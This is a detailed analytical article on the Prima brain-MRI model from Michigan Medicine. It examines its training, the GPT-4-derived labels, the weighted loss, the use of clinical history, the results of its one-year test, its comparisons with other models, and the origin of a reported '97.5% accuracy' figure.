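The "one year" in descriptions of Prima refers to the test period. In the journal abstract, Lyu and colleagues describe a one-year study of 29,431 MRI studies, and Fromson writes that Hollon's team tested Prima "over the course of a year". The patients were scanned between June 2023 and May 2024, and Prima takes about 75 minutes to process all the studies. Neither the paper nor the university's announcement says that the training, or the project as a whole, took a year.

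The project probably took longer than the 50-day training run. The group searched the archive on 31 May 2023, and Lyu and colleagues posted their first preprint on 7 February 2025, about 20 months later. The run would account for 8% of that period. The average AUROC without clinical history was 90.1% in both the first preprint and the later one, which suggests that the group did not retrain the transformers in between.

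The paper doesn't give a date for the final run. It lists version 2.3.1 of PyTorch, the software library used for training. That version came out in June 2024, so if the final run used it, the run started after the last test scan.

The same work would have taken 400 days on a single GPU. One GPU would also have had room for only about an eighth as many studies in each batch, which could have made the model worse, since contrastive training tends to benefit from large batches.

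### How the run fit on one node

#### Saved tokens

Saving the tokens in advance also reduced the data from an estimated 26 terabytes to 1.6, making it easier to move. The smaller set is still too large for a node's main memory, so the node has to keep reading from storage.

The University of Michigan lists two kinds of network connection on Armis2. At their full rated speeds, reading the whole dataset once would take:

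| Connection | Saved tokens | Uncompressed blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet, 1 gigabit per second | 3.6 hours | 58 hours |
| InfiniBand, 40 gigabits per second | 5 minutes | 1.4 hours |

Real transfers are slower. The extra copies of abnormal studies also make a full pass through the training set about 2.8 times as long, unless the node keeps some studies in memory.

#### Hierarchy and FlashAttention

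During training, a GPU has to store many intermediate results until it has calculated how to adjust the parameters. In ordinary self-attention, these include a table of weights for every pair of tokens. For an average sequence of 570 tokens, each table has about 325,000 entries. With 16 heads, 15 layers and 25 sequences, the tables for one study take up about 4 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. A flat transformer with the same layers and heads would need about 97 gigabytes for the same study, twice the memory of an L40S.

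The group also used FlashAttention, a method that Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022. It processes the tokens in small groups in the GPU's fastest memory and keeps running totals instead of the full tables. It recalculates the attention weights when training needs them again. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as ordinary attention's, but memory use grows in proportion to the number of tokens instead of its square.

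FlashAttention doesn't reduce the number of comparisons, so the hierarchy still saves a lot of computation. But FlashAttention may have made it possible to train the flat transformer in the group's ablations.

#### A small model

The sequence and study transformers have 56.6 million parameters in total. Lyu and colleagues used the smallest version of GPT-2, called "gpt2" in a public software library, as the text encoder, which adds about 124 million. Together, the roughly 180 million parameters would need about 3 gigabytes of memory at standard precision with Adam, a common training algorithm that stores two extra numbers for each parameter. Most of each GPU's 48 gigabytes would remain free for the scans.

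The patient discrimination objective also made training five times faster in a comparison covering the first 70,000 steps. If that speed-up had lasted for the whole run, training without the objective would have taken 250 days, but the gap could have narrowed later.

### Could it have been faster?

Lyu and colleagues also plot performance against computation, measured in exaFLOPs, or billions of billions of arithmetic operations. The computation axis appears to end at about 60. Sixty exaFLOPs over 9,600 GPU-hours is an average of about 1.7 trillion operations per second per GPU. NVIDIA rates the L40S at about 92 trillion per second for standard 32-bit arithmetic, so the run would have used less than 2% of the GPUs' rated speed.

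The paper doesn't explain how the group counted operations, and the count may be incomplete. If it is roughly right, the GPUs spent much of the time either idle, perhaps waiting for data, or doing work slowed by limited memory speed.

Training HLIP, the laboratory's later model, took only about a day on the same number of GPUs, which also suggests that Prima's 50 days were more than necessary. HLIP had the advantages of starting from parameters already trained on photographs and using ten scans per study by default during training. Even so, a hospital with a similar archive might be able to train a model in less than seven weeks.

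### The effect of longer training

During the 50 days, the group measured progress by testing how often Prima could match a scan to its report, and a report to its scan, in groups of 100 test studies. A test counted as a success if Prima ranked the correct match first, which random guessing would do 1% of the time. Accuracy in both directions was still rising at the end, on a plot with a scale from 17.5% to 35%.

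Lyu and colleagues call this increase "unbounded", but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and the practical limit is lower because many reports are nearly identical. If 40 of the 100 reports were identical and the rest were all different, even a perfect model would match only one of the 40 on average, so its accuracy would be 61%.

The plot also doesn't show whether longer training improves diagnosis. For example, Prima could get better at matching by representing a lesion's location more precisely, without getting better at deciding whether the lesion is a tumor. To find out, the group would need to train classifiers on versions of Prima saved at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days, and it reports no such test.

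### The effect of more data

The group trained Prima on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of UM-220K (22,114 to 221,147 studies). In one comparison, they tracked how often the correct report was among the top five matches over up to 250,000 training steps. Models trained on more studies did better. With the same batch size and number of steps, a model trained on 10% of the data processes each study ten times as often as one trained on all of it, which gives it more opportunity to memorize individual cases.

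In the other comparison, they measured the AUROC for diagnosis, averaged over all the tasks and within 12 groups of diagnoses. The average rose with the amount of data and didn't level off. The only average given as a number is 90.1%, for the full dataset.

In this second experiment, the group reduced the data for both the contrastive training and the classifier. The full archive has 335 cases of Dandy-Walker malformation, so a random 10% would contain about 34. A classifier would have trouble learning the condition from so few examples even if the embeddings were excellent. Training the transformers on 10% of the studies and the classifier on all of them would separate the effects of the two reductions.

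The classifier's training data probably matters a great deal, since the classifier trained on BLIP-2's embeddings reached 88.0% even though BLIP-2 had no contrastive training on the Michigan scans. Prima's lead of 2.1 points reflects both its training on those scans and its three-dimensional design, so the training alone may have contributed more or less than 2.1 points.

### Will more data keep helping?

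Lyu and colleagues write that performance "will continue to improve with additional health system training data". They compare their results with the scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues described for language models in 2020, in which the error falls smoothly as the data, the model and the computation grow. A common form of such a law for data is:

$$E(D) = c + aD^{-b}$$

Here *E* is the error, *D* is the amount of data, *a* and *b* describe how fast the error falls, and *c* is the error that would remain even with unlimited data. The prediction for larger datasets depends heavily on *c*, which is hard to estimate from four points that span only a tenfold range.

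The table shows two hypothetical curves, with *E* defined as 100% minus the AUROC. Only the 90.1% is a real result.

| Share of UM-220K | AUROC if *c* = 0 | AUROC if *c* = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| 20% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| 50% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| 100% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Ten times UM-220K | 93.0% | 91.4% |

The curves never differ by more than 0.4 points within the range tested, and chance differences between training runs could easily hide a gap that small. With ten times as much data, one curve would show an improvement of 2.9 points and the other 1.3.

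More data of the same kind probably can't remove some of the remaining error. If radiologists routinely leave a minor finding out of their reports, a larger archive will contain more of the same omissions. Errors in the test labels also limit the score. If 10% of the patients labeled with a rare disease don't have it, even a perfect model would have an AUROC of about 95%, because those patients would score no higher than the average patient without the disease.

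The experiment also covers only one model size. A model with 56.6 million parameters might stop benefiting from new data sooner than a larger one. The group says its results support further gains "even at fixed model capacity and compute budget". That claim is reasonable for a modest increase in data but much less certain for a tenfold one.

Michigan would have to wait about 20 years to test a tenfold increase with its own scans, if its archive keeps doubling every six years. Combining the archives of several health systems would be faster and would add other scanners, protocols and reporting styles. That variety could make the model more reliable at new hospitals, but nobody can estimate the gain from the Michigan experiments, because every training study came from the same health system. The NeuroVFM results don't provide an estimate either, because Kondepudi and colleagues changed the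 training method as well as the data.

### Speed after training

Once trained, Prima processed 29,438 test studies in about 75 minutes on one L40S, an average of about 0.15 seconds per study. Lyu and colleagues also give a time of less than three seconds per study. The shorter figure comes from a large job, in which the computer can load one study while it processes another. The longer one may be the time for a single study from start to finish.

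The 75 minutes may also leave out the compression step. An average study's uncompressed blocks total about 119 megabytes, so processing 6.5 studies per second would require reading almost 800 megabytes per second. Reading already compressed, saved tokens would require only about 50 megabytes per second. A hospital using Prima on new scans would have to compress them first.

Either speed is more than enough for Michigan, where about 80 eligible studies a day came in during the test year. At three seconds each, one GPU would need about four minutes a day to process them. The paper doesn't say whether either speed accounts for the time to transfer the images from the hospital's archive.

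Explaining a prediction takes longer. To mark the regions that influenced a diagnosis, the group used LIME, a method that removes random sets of tokens and measures how the scores change. The group ran Prima on 3,000 altered versions of each sequence it examined. At the speed of the 75-minute test, that would take up to about 18 seconds for an average sequence, or more than seven minutes for all 25 sequences in a study.

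## Training the diagnostic classifier and adding clinical history

After the contrastive training, studies that show the same disease tend to have similar embeddings, though the group has not yet trained Prima to name any disease. For each test patient with Dandy-Walker malformation, Lyu and colleagues found the 20 training studies with the closest embeddings. On average, about four of the 20 also showed the malformation, 134 times its rate in the whole archive. The rest did not, so a diagnosis copied from the nearest neighbors would often be wrong.

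Prima can also diagnose a scan by comparing its embedding with that of a text naming the disease. This zero-shot method needs no labels, and its average AUROC over the 52 diagnoses was 75.7%. A small classifier trained on labeled studies raised the average to 90.1% without changing the transformers.

### Labeling the reports

To train the classifier, the group needed a yes or no for each of 52 diagnoses in each of 221,147 studies, or 11.5 million answers. It extracted them from the radiology reports in two steps:

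1. A keyword search picked out the reports that might mention the diagnosis. For a subdural hematoma, a collection of blood between the brain and the skull, the report had to contain both "subdural" and "hemat".
2. GPT-4 received each of these reports with a standard prompt that gave the diagnosis and the keywords, and answered "yes" or "no".

Keywords alone would not have been enough, because radiologists often mention a disease to rule it out. In the report on the man with lung cancer, for instance, the radiologist found no evidence of a Chiari malformation, in which part of the cerebellum extends into the spinal canal. A search for "Chiari" would pick out this report, but GPT-4 should answer "no".

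The search also avoids millions of GPT-4 queries and reduces false positives in the labels for rare diseases. If GPT-4 wrongly answered "yes" for only one report in a thousand, asking it about Dandy-Walker malformation in all 220,000 reports would add about 220 false cases to the 335 in the dataset.

The keyword search can miss synonyms. If the only keywords were "subdural" and "hemat", and a report had to contain both, the search would miss a report of a "subdural hemorrhage", and the study would presumably count as negative.

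### How accurate the labels are

Anna-Katharina Meissner, one of the paper's authors, labeled 100 reports for each of five diagnoses, and the group compared her answers with GPT-4's.

| | Both yes | Only Meissner yes | Only GPT-4 yes | Both no | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ischemic stroke | 47 | 1 | 5 | 47 | 94% |
| Brain abscess | 30 | 2 | 2 | 66 | 96% |
| Arachnoid cyst | 66 | 7 | 0 | 27 | 93% |
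| Meningioma | 79 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 93% |
| Chiari malformation | 23 | 0 | 6 | 71 | 94% |

Lyu and colleagues report the average, 94.0%, as GPT-4's accuracy, with a margin of 1.1 points. The margin matches the standard deviation of the five results, so it measures how much the results vary across these diagnoses and does not cover the 47 diagnoses that nobody checked.

GPT-4 made different kinds of error on diagnoses with similar average scores. It found every Chiari malformation, but six of its 29 positive answers were wrong. It made no false claims of an arachnoid cyst, a fluid-filled sac in the membranes around the brain, but missed seven of the 73 that Meissner found.

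The samples also contain far more positive cases than a random sample from the archive would. Meissner found a meningioma in 84 of the 100 reports for that diagnosis, so the reports had probably already passed the keyword search. If so, the check doesn't measure how many cases the search missed.

Lyu and colleagues call GPT-4's accuracy comparable to that of expert annotators, but they don't report how often two experts agree on the same reports, which they would need to know to support the claim. Experts might well disagree about how to label hedged statements, since a yes-or-no label leaves no room for doubt. For example, the changes in the lung cancer patient's white matter are "nonspecific" but "likely represent" small-vessel disease, according to his report.

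The comparison also tests only how well GPT-4 interprets a report. If the radiologist overlooked a tumor, the correct label is still "no". The group also used GPT-4's labels as the correct answers in the one-year test, so that test can't reveal mistakes that GPT-4 makes consistently.

### From one embedding to 52 scores

The classifier is a multilayer perceptron with three layers, a simple network in which each layer multiplies its input by trained weights and passes the result through a nonlinear function. It takes the full study embedding of 10,240 numbers, not the 128-number version that the group used to compare scans with text, and outputs 52 scores between 0 and 1.

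The scores don't have to add up to 1, because one patient can have several diagnoses. A tumor often comes with swelling, for example, and a shunt catheter with enlarged ventricles. Some categories also overlap, so a patient with a high-grade glioma should score high for both "high-grade glioma" and "glioma".

Because one network produces all 52 scores, it can use what it learns about one diagnosis for another. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it learned which diagnoses occur together or resemble each other. They found, for example, that the score for one type of brain tumor was often fairly good at identifying patients with another type. Learning these relationships would help the model list plausible diagnoses, but the same pattern would appear if it had trouble telling the tumors apart.

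The group kept the transformers frozen while it trained the classifier. This reduced the compute needed for training and the risk of overfitting, since a few hundred cases of a rare disease are too few to adjust 56.6 million parameters. However, the classifier can't recover a detail that the study embedding lacks.

Another possible drawback is that the transformers had already trained on the same studies and may have partly memorized their reports. The training embeddings would then reflect the reports more closely than new patients' embeddings do, and the classifier could learn to rely too much on the embeddings. The one-year test used later scans, so this wouldn't have inflated its results, but it could have lowered them.

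During training, Lyu's group saved several versions of the classifier and used studies held out from the training data to choose the best version for each diagnosis. The 52 scores may therefore come from many versions of the network. The group doesn't state how many studies it held out for this purpose. The 254 it used to monitor the matching of scans and reports would be too few, since they would contain an average of 0.4 cases of Dandy-Walker malformation.

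### Giving rare diagnoses more weight

Only 335 of the 221,147 studies, or 0.15%, show a Dandy-Walker malformation. A classifier that gave every study a score of 0.0015 would be nearly right on all but those 335. Its average loss under binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions, would be only 0.011, so learning to find the real cases would reduce the loss very little.

The group used a weighted version. For one study, the loss is:

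$$L_{class} = \frac{1}{52}\Big(\sum_{i \in Y} p_i \log\frac{1}{\hat{y}_i} + \sum_{i \in N} \log\frac{1}{1-\hat{y}_i}\Big)$$

Here *Y* is the set of diagnoses labeled "yes" for this study, *N* is the set of all the others, and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the classifier's score for diagnosis *i*. The weight *p<sub>i</sub>* is the number of negative studies divided by the number of positive ones. For Dandy-Walker malformation, it is:

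$$p = \frac{221{,}147 - 335}{335} = \frac{220{,}812}{335} \approx 659$$

Each positive case counts as much as 659 negative ones, so the 335 cases together have the same weight as all the other studies. If the classifier gives a score of 0.1 to a patient who has the malformation, the loss for this diagnosis is 659 × 2.30, or about 1,520, before division by 52. The same score for a patient without the malformation adds 0.105. For a diagnosis present in a fifth of the studies, each positive case would have a weight of 4.

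The weight also magnifies false positives in the labels. If GPT-4 wrongly labels a study as a case of Dandy-Walker malformation, that study counts 659 times as a positive, while a real case that GPT-4 misses counts once as a negative.

Weighting also changes what the scores mean. If a patient's true probability of having the disease is *π*, the score that minimizes the expected loss is:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi + 1 - \pi}$$

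For Dandy-Walker malformation, a perfectly trained classifier would give these scores:

| True probability | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.015% | 9% |
| 0.15% (the average) | 50% |
| 1% | 87% |
| 10% | 99% |

A score of 87% would therefore mean that the patient probably doesn't have the malformation, though the risk is well above average. This doesn't affect the AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank patients. But a doctor who read the score as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

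Lyu and colleagues describe Prima's scores as well calibrated, meaning that a prediction's confidence matches how often it is right. They measured this with balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative cases equal weight, as the training loss does. To get actual probabilities, a hospital would have to adjust the scores for how common each disease is among its own patients.

### Where the clinical history enters

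Prima receives no clinical history during the contrastive training. The group added it only at the classifier stage:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, extracts the patient's clinical history and the indication (the reason for the scan) from the radiology report.
2. Another OpenAI model, text-embedding-3-small, converts this text to an embedding of 1,536 numbers.
3. The group joins these numbers to the 10,240 from the scan and trains a classifier on the resulting 11,776.

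With clinical history added, the average AUROC rose from 90.1% to about 92% (the preprint gives both 92.0% and 92.1%). The preprint gives no margin of error for this gain. The "± 5.5%" beside the average appears to describe how much AUROC varies across the 52 diagnoses.

The transformers produce the same study embedding whatever the history contains. A radiologist who learns that a patient's left arm is weak can go back and examine the part of the brain that controls it, but Prima can't. Its classifier can only interpret the existing embedding differently, for instance by treating a bright ring as more likely to be a metastasis if the patient has cancer.

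#### Medical record or radiology report

In the methods section of their preprint, Lyu and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini took the clinical history from the radiology report, where it is usually a line or two. In the main text, they name the electronic medical record as the source, which is less specific but compatible, since hospitals keep reports in that record. EMJ's *AI Model Reads Brain MRI in Seconds* reports that Prima "incorporated patients' clinical histories", which could suggest that it uses the whole medical record, but Lyu and colleagues list detailed clinical notes as an input for future work.

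A new scan has no report yet, so to use this version of Prima in time to help the radiologist, a hospital would have to take the history from the doctor's request or the patient's notes, where the wording may differ. It would also have to run the text through OpenAI's embedding model, or retrain the classifier with another one.

The report also contains the radiologist's findings. If GPT-4o-mini included a finding in the history by mistake, the classifier would receive part of the answer. The preprint describes no check of the extracted text for such errors.

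### Could the history give away the diagnosis?

Even a correctly extracted history can include the diagnosis. The lung cancer patient's report lists his history as "NSCLC with brain mets" (non-small-cell lung cancer with brain metastases). Brain metastasis is one of the 52 diagnoses, so a classifier could make this diagnosis without using the scan. Histories that mention earlier operations would also help it predict "craniotomy", "resection cavity" and "catheter".

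The label isn't independent of the history either, because GPT-4 labeled the same report from which GPT-4o-mini took the history. Suppose a surgeon has removed a patient's only metastasis and the new scan shows no tumor. If GPT-4 answered "yes" because the history mentions metastases, the classifier could answer "yes" from the same history and be scored as correct.

The published results are consistent with some effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues used no histories in the February 2025 version, where the highest AUROC for any diagnosis was 98.5%. In the later version, the AUROC for high-grade glioma was 99.7%. If the results from scans alone did not change between versions, the gap between high-grade glioma's AUROC and a perfect score shrank by at least 80%, from 1.5 points or more to 0.3. The average gap across diagnoses shrank by only about a fifth. Patients with high-grade gliomas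 have repeated scans, and after the first diagnosis, their histories would normally name the tumor.

The AUROC for arachnoid cysts, which doctors often find by chance, improved less in relative terms. It rose from 76.4% to 78.3%, reducing the distance from a perfect score by about 8%. Two diagnoses are weak evidence, though, and a history can help in other ways, such as by providing the patient's age or symptoms.

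Radiologists also have access to known diagnoses, so it is fair for the model to use them, but this affects how to interpret the two-point gain. In a follow-up scan, the doctors already know about the tumor and want to learn whether it has changed. A quick preliminary diagnosis is most valuable when the disease is new and therefore not yet in the patient's history.

The preprint doesn't test how much of the gain comes from known diagnoses. The group could do so in several ways:

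- Train a classifier on the history alone. If it did nearly as well for high-grade glioma as the full version, the history probably names the tumor in most cases.
- Report the gain separately for patients' first scans and for follow-ups.
- Remove the names of diseases and operations from the histories and measure how much of the gain remains.

A misleading history could also make the diagnosis worse, as it did for radiologists in some of the experiments Castillo and colleagues reviewed. The Michigan group could measure this by giving Prima a different patient's history, but the preprint reports no such experiment. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes a later model, Neuro-VL, that resisted misleading clinical assumptions more reliably than leading models from OpenAI and Google. But Neuro-VL is a conversational model trained on nearly a million studies,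 so the result doesn't show how Prima's classifier would respond to a wrong history.

### Priority and referral

The group trained two more classifiers on the frozen transformers' output. Both have three layers, like the diagnostic classifier, but different outputs:

| | Priority | Referral |
|---|---|---|
| Output | One of three levels: normal, medium or high | A separate score for each of 15 specialties |
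| Loss | Categorical cross-entropy | Weighted binary cross-entropy |
| Example of a target | High for a subdural hematoma | Neuroimmunology for multiple sclerosis |

The 15 specialties are six branches of neurosurgery, such as vascular and skull base surgery, and nine of neurology, such as stroke and epilepsy.

Categorical cross-entropy ignores the order of the priority levels. If a scan is urgent, the loss depends only on the probability the classifier gives to "high", so calling the scan normal is penalized no more than calling it medium. The group also tried two methods that take the order into account, but categorical cross-entropy gave the best results overall.

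The targets for both classifiers come from a fixed table that assigns a priority and a referral to each diagnosis, not from records of how quickly Michigan's doctors acted or which specialist they called. Fromson writes that researchers designed Prima "to recommend which subspecialty provider should be alerted". This accurately describes the output, but the model learned those recommendations from the table.

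The labels record only whether a disease is present, which limits what the classifiers can learn. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a patient with newly diagnosed multiple sclerosis, who should see a neuroimmunologist. But a patient whose neurologist has treated the disease for ten years would have the same label. A large, fresh subdural hematoma and a small, old one also have the same label, although the first may need surgery within hours.

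The histories could help distinguish new disease from known disease, but these classifiers apparently don't receive them. They use only the transformers' output, and their results are identical in the February 2025 version and the later one, which added histories to the diagnostic classifier.

Since the targets follow directly from the diagnoses, the group could instead have applied the table to Prima's 52 diagnostic scores. The preprint doesn't compare this simpler method with the separate classifiers, so it is unclear whether the classifiers perform better.

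The table has advantages over records of doctors' actual referrals. Those referrals depend partly on where patients live, their insurance coverage and which specialists have appointments, and a model trained on them could learn to repeat those inequalities. The table is also easy to inspect and change. Another hospital that disagreed with a recommendation could edit the entry and retrain only the small classifier.

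## What the one-year test showed

Hollon's group tested Prima on brain MRI studies from one year of routine care at Michigan Medicine, 1 June 2023 to 30 May 2024. The test was offline and did not affect anyone's care. The group compared Prima's scores with the diagnoses in the radiologists' reports.

Lyu and colleagues report 29,431 studies in the journal abstract, but 29,435 and 29,438 in different places in the preprint. These differences are too small to matter. The preprint also gives 29,435 as the number of patients, which can't equal the number of studies if anyone had two scans that year. Fromson's figure of "more than 30,000" studies is too high.

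Lyu and colleagues write that they included every patient with a brain MRI "without exclusion", though they also applied the UM-220K criteria, which require a report and at least two sequences. It is unclear how many test studies this removed, because the preprint's chart of excluded studies covers only the training data. Nobody picked out clear or typical cases from the remaining studies, so the test includes the unusual protocols and combinations of diseases that a hospital sees in practice.

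The group calculated in advance that it needed at least 22,338 studies. The calculation was for a simpler task, telling normal scans from abnormal ones, and started from the 78% AUROC of Gauriau's triage model. It is of little use for judging how precise the results are for rare diseases, which depends mainly on the number of positive cases. If Dandy-Walker malformation was as common in the test year as in UM-220K, the test had about 45 cases. With that many cases and an AUROC of 92%, the 95% margin of error would be five to six points either way.

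### Results for the 52 diagnoses

Prima's average AUROC was 92.0% with the patient's clinical history and 90.1% with the scan alone. With the history, results ranged from 78.3% for arachnoid cysts to 99.7% for high-grade gliomas. The preprint's averages for each group of diagnoses must come from the scan-only version, because the average for cysts is below every individual result with the history.

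| Group of diagnoses | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Developmental disorders | 96.7% |
| Inflammation | 95.2% |
| Pediatric tumors | 95.0% |
| Spine | 94.3% |
| Traces of surgery | 93.5% |
| Adult tumors | 92.3% |
| Ventricles | 90.6% |
| Structural changes | 89.0% |
| Pituitary region | 88.9% |
| Ischemic disease (strokes and blocked vessels) | 88.5% |
| Hemorrhage | 87.7% |
| Injury | 86.6% |
| Malformed blood vessels | 85.3% |
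| Infection | 85.0% |
| Cysts | 77.5% |

Prima performed below its overall average on hemorrhage, injury and infection, although a quick diagnosis often matters most for these conditions. It also did badly on cysts, perhaps partly because radiologists leave some small, harmless ones out of their reports, and those studies then count as negative.

The high score for pediatric tumors may be partly due to the patients' ages. If nine in ten of the patients without such a tumor were adults, a model that scored every child above every adult, and otherwise guessed, would reach an AUROC of 95% without detecting any tumors. Prima's embeddings do contain information about age. Age can't explain the results in general, since the average AUROC over all diagnoses was still 91% among patients under 34, but an AUROC calculated among children alone would better show how well Prima detects pediatric tumors.

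A similar problem affects other diagnoses, because most of the negative cases are easy. Telling a glioma from a healthy brain is much easier than telling it from a metastasis. If a model ranked a glioma above 99% of ordinary scans but only 60% of similar-looking ones, and the similar-looking ones made up 5% of the comparison scans, its AUROC would still be 97%. The test therefore measures how well Prima picks out patients with a disease from everyone who had a brain scan, which is easier than choosing between two plausible diagnoses.

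The AUROC can also make the false-alarm rate look lower than it is. The table estimates that rate for a hospital that wants to find 90% of cases, assuming that the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width.

| AUROC | Prima's result for | Patients without the disease who are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 78.3% | Arachnoid cyst | 57% |
| 92.0% | Average diagnosis | 24% |
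| 99.7% | High-grade glioma | 0.5% |

If all 52 diagnoses had a false alarm rate of 24%, Prima would raise about 12 false alarms for every healthy patient. A hospital could set stricter thresholds, but would then miss more cases.

### Priority and referral

Prima's priority scores had a correlation of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 0.70) with the three levels of urgency, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Errors between the extremes, such as rating a high-priority scan as normal, were the least common. This is reassuring because such an error could leave an urgent scan at the back of the queue.

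For referrals, the average AUROC was 85.1% across six branches of neurosurgery and 89.1% across nine of neurology. The correct answers for both tasks came from the group's table linking diagnoses to priorities and specialties. The test therefore measured how well Prima reproduced the table, but not whether its recommendations would have got patients to the right doctor sooner.

The test also did not involve any alerts, and the published study describes no working alert system. Fromson writes that Prima "can automatically alert providers", attributing the point to Hollon, and Radiology Business reports that the system "was configured" to do so. A hospital could build such alerts on Prima's scores.

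### Comparison with other models

According to the journal abstract, Prima outperformed "other state-of-the-art general and medical AI models". The comparison covered ten models in three families:

- CLIP and similar models, which match images with text. The group tested two sizes of CLIP, two medical versions (PubMedCLIP and BiomedCLIP) and BLIP-2.
- Four versions of LLaVA, which answers questions about images. One was a medical version and another was designed for three-dimensional scenes.
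- Med-Flamingo, a medical model that accepts several images at once.

For the first comparison, which was zero-shot, Lyu and colleagues drew up to 100 positive studies for each diagnosis and an equal number of negative ones. Balancing the groups doesn't bias the AUROC, but with 100 studies in each, an AUROC near 75% has a margin of error of about seven points.

Most of the other models couldn't take in a whole study, so Hollon chose the most useful type of sequence for each diagnosis, and the group gave the models slices from that type. A CLIP model compared each slice with a sentence such as "A Brain MRI scan of a patient with [disease]", and the best-matching slice determined the score. The LLaVA models answered a yes-or-no question about each slice. The group tried several wordings and reported the best result for each task, which slightly favors the other models.

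In the second comparison, the group used the five CLIP-type models to embed every slice in a study, averaged the embeddings and trained the same kind of classifier as Prima's on all of UM-220K. The table shows the average AUROC in both comparisons. Prima received no clinical histories in either comparison.

| Model | Zero-shot | With a classifier trained on UM-220K |
|---|---|---|
| Prima | 75.7% | 90.1% |
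| BLIP-2 | 47.6% | 88.0% |
| BiomedCLIP | 48.3% | 88.0% |
| CLIP, large | 47.4% | 87.8% |
| PubMedCLIP | 48.8% | 87.7% |
| CLIP, base | 49.9% | 85.6% |

When used without a classifier to diagnose brain MRIs, the other five models did no better than guessing. Prima scored more than 25 points higher, which shows that it had learned something from its training on reports. This lead doesn't show that Prima's architecture is better, because Prima had trained on the hospital's own scans and the other models had not.

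The second comparison is fairer, and Prima's lead falls to between 2.1 and 4.6 points. BLIP-2 gained 40 points from the labeled Michigan studies even though its slices were combined by averaging, which is a crude method. A lesion visible on ten of 1,600 slices contributes less than 1% of the average. The average may also reflect which sequences the hospital acquired, and therefore what the doctor suspected, which could explain the gain. The group could measure this by training a classifier on only the names of each study and its sequences. If that classifier scored well, part of every model's result, including Prima's, would come from the choice of protocol.

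Isolating the effect of Prima's design requires changing the architecture while keeping the training data and objectives the same. The comparison with the flat transformer, which scored 4.6 points below Prima, comes closest to this, although the group may not have achieved that model's best possible performance.

The models in the comparison are also old by current standards. The group left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused to diagnose MRI images, but the same laboratory has since obtained answers from newer ones. In the Neuro-VL paper, Hollon reports that Neuro-VL beat GPT-5.4 by an average of 15.9 points and NeuroVFM, Prima's successor, by 23.0, which puts GPT-5.4 about seven points ahead of NeuroVFM. That benchmark uses multiple-choice-style questions, which may suit a conversational model better, but the result suggests that a general model from 2026 would be a much stronger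 competitor than any in Prima's test.

Kondepudi and colleagues tested NeuroVFM on scans from the same year used to test Prima and reported an average AUROC of 92.5% for MRI. That average covers 74 diagnoses, while Prima's 92.0% covers 52, so the half-point difference doesn't show which model is better.

### Scans from outside Michigan

Lyu and colleagues also ran Prima and its diagnostic classifier on four public datasets without further training. The table shows the true positive rate, the share of patients with the disease whom Prima identified.

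| Dataset | Disease | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BraTS | Glioma | 97.5% |
| Public stroke dataset | Stroke | 89.8% |
| NYUMets (New York University) | Brain metastasis | 88.3% |
| UCSF-BMSR (University of California, San Francisco) | Brain metastasis | 81.7% |

These results are encouraging because Prima still recognized the diseases in scans from other institutions. But the group reports no false positive rates for these datasets. A model that diagnosed a glioma in everyone would have a 100% true positive rate on BraTS, so that rate means little unless we also know how often Prima flags healthy people.

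Prima missed more than one in six patients in the San Francisco dataset. Those patients had metastases treated with stereotactic radiosurgery, focused radiation that doctors use mainly for small tumors. The lower score is consistent with Prima losing small lesions when it converts scans to thicker slices and compresses them, though the two metastasis datasets may differ in other ways.

Metastases were also a weak point for the retrained Prima in Zhao and colleagues' tests on public scans, which did include healthy people.

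Lyu and colleagues used another group of public datasets to test whether Prima's embeddings contain information about conditions outside the 52 diagnoses. They trained small classifiers to recognize autism in ABIDE and dementia in ADNI and OASIS, using four fifths of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this five times. Prima matched or exceeded published results from models built for these tasks. This supports the claim that the embeddings are useful for research, but they trained and tested each classifier on different scans from the same dataset, so a hospital with no labeled scans of its own couldn't count on similar results.

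### The "97.5% accuracy" figure

Fromson writes in the university's announcement that Prima detected neurological conditions "with up to 97.5% accuracy", but does not name the measure or the dataset. Radiology Business repeated the figure alongside the list of more than 50 conditions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Evolution of Magnetic Resonance Imaging Interpretation* (2026), an article in the Neurocritical Care Society's Currents, did the same in a paragraph about the one-year test.

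The journal abstract doesn't contain the figure, and it can't be Prima's highest AUROC, which was 99.7%. The closest match in the preprint is a true positive rate of 97.53% for gliomas in BraTS, a public dataset. If that is the source, the figure covers one disease, not the 52 diagnoses, and doesn't come from the year of Michigan patients. It would also leave out false alarms, which a measure of accuracy would include, because every patient in BraTS has a glioma. Neither the announcement nor the articles that repeat the figure confirm this source, so the measure behind it remains unknown.

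The average AUROC of 92.0% is a better summary of the test, though it isn't an accuracy either.

### Whether Prima uses the diseased part of the scan

A model can reach the right diagnosis for the wrong reason, for example by recognizing the scanning protocol used for tumors instead of the tumor itself. The group checked for this with LIME, which gives each volume token a weight for its contribution to the score.

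Experts had outlined the tumors in the BraTS scans, so Lyu and colleagues could check whether the tokens with the highest weights overlapped the tumor. They compared this overlap with that of randomly chosen tokens.

| Tokens considered | Prima | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 83.2% | 10.2% |
| Top 3 | 98.0% | 27.8% |
| Top 10 | 99.6% | 62.1% |

In 98.0% of cases, at least one of the three most important tokens overlapped the tumor, though the other two may not have. The top-1 result is stricter because it counts only the most important token, which was outside the tumor in about one case in six.

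Even so, 83.2% is far above the 10.2% expected by chance, so Prima's glioma scores clearly depend on the tumor. The evidence is weaker for other diseases. Each block covers several centimeters of the head, so a large glioma is easy to hit, and a hit on a tiny metastasis would be less precise. The group gave Prima only one sequence at a time for this analysis, whereas a normal prediction uses the whole study.

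Some cases support the same conclusion. In a child with a tumor at the back of the brain and enlarged ventricles, the tokens that mattered for the tumor were at the back of the brain, and those that mattered for the enlargement were in the ventricles.

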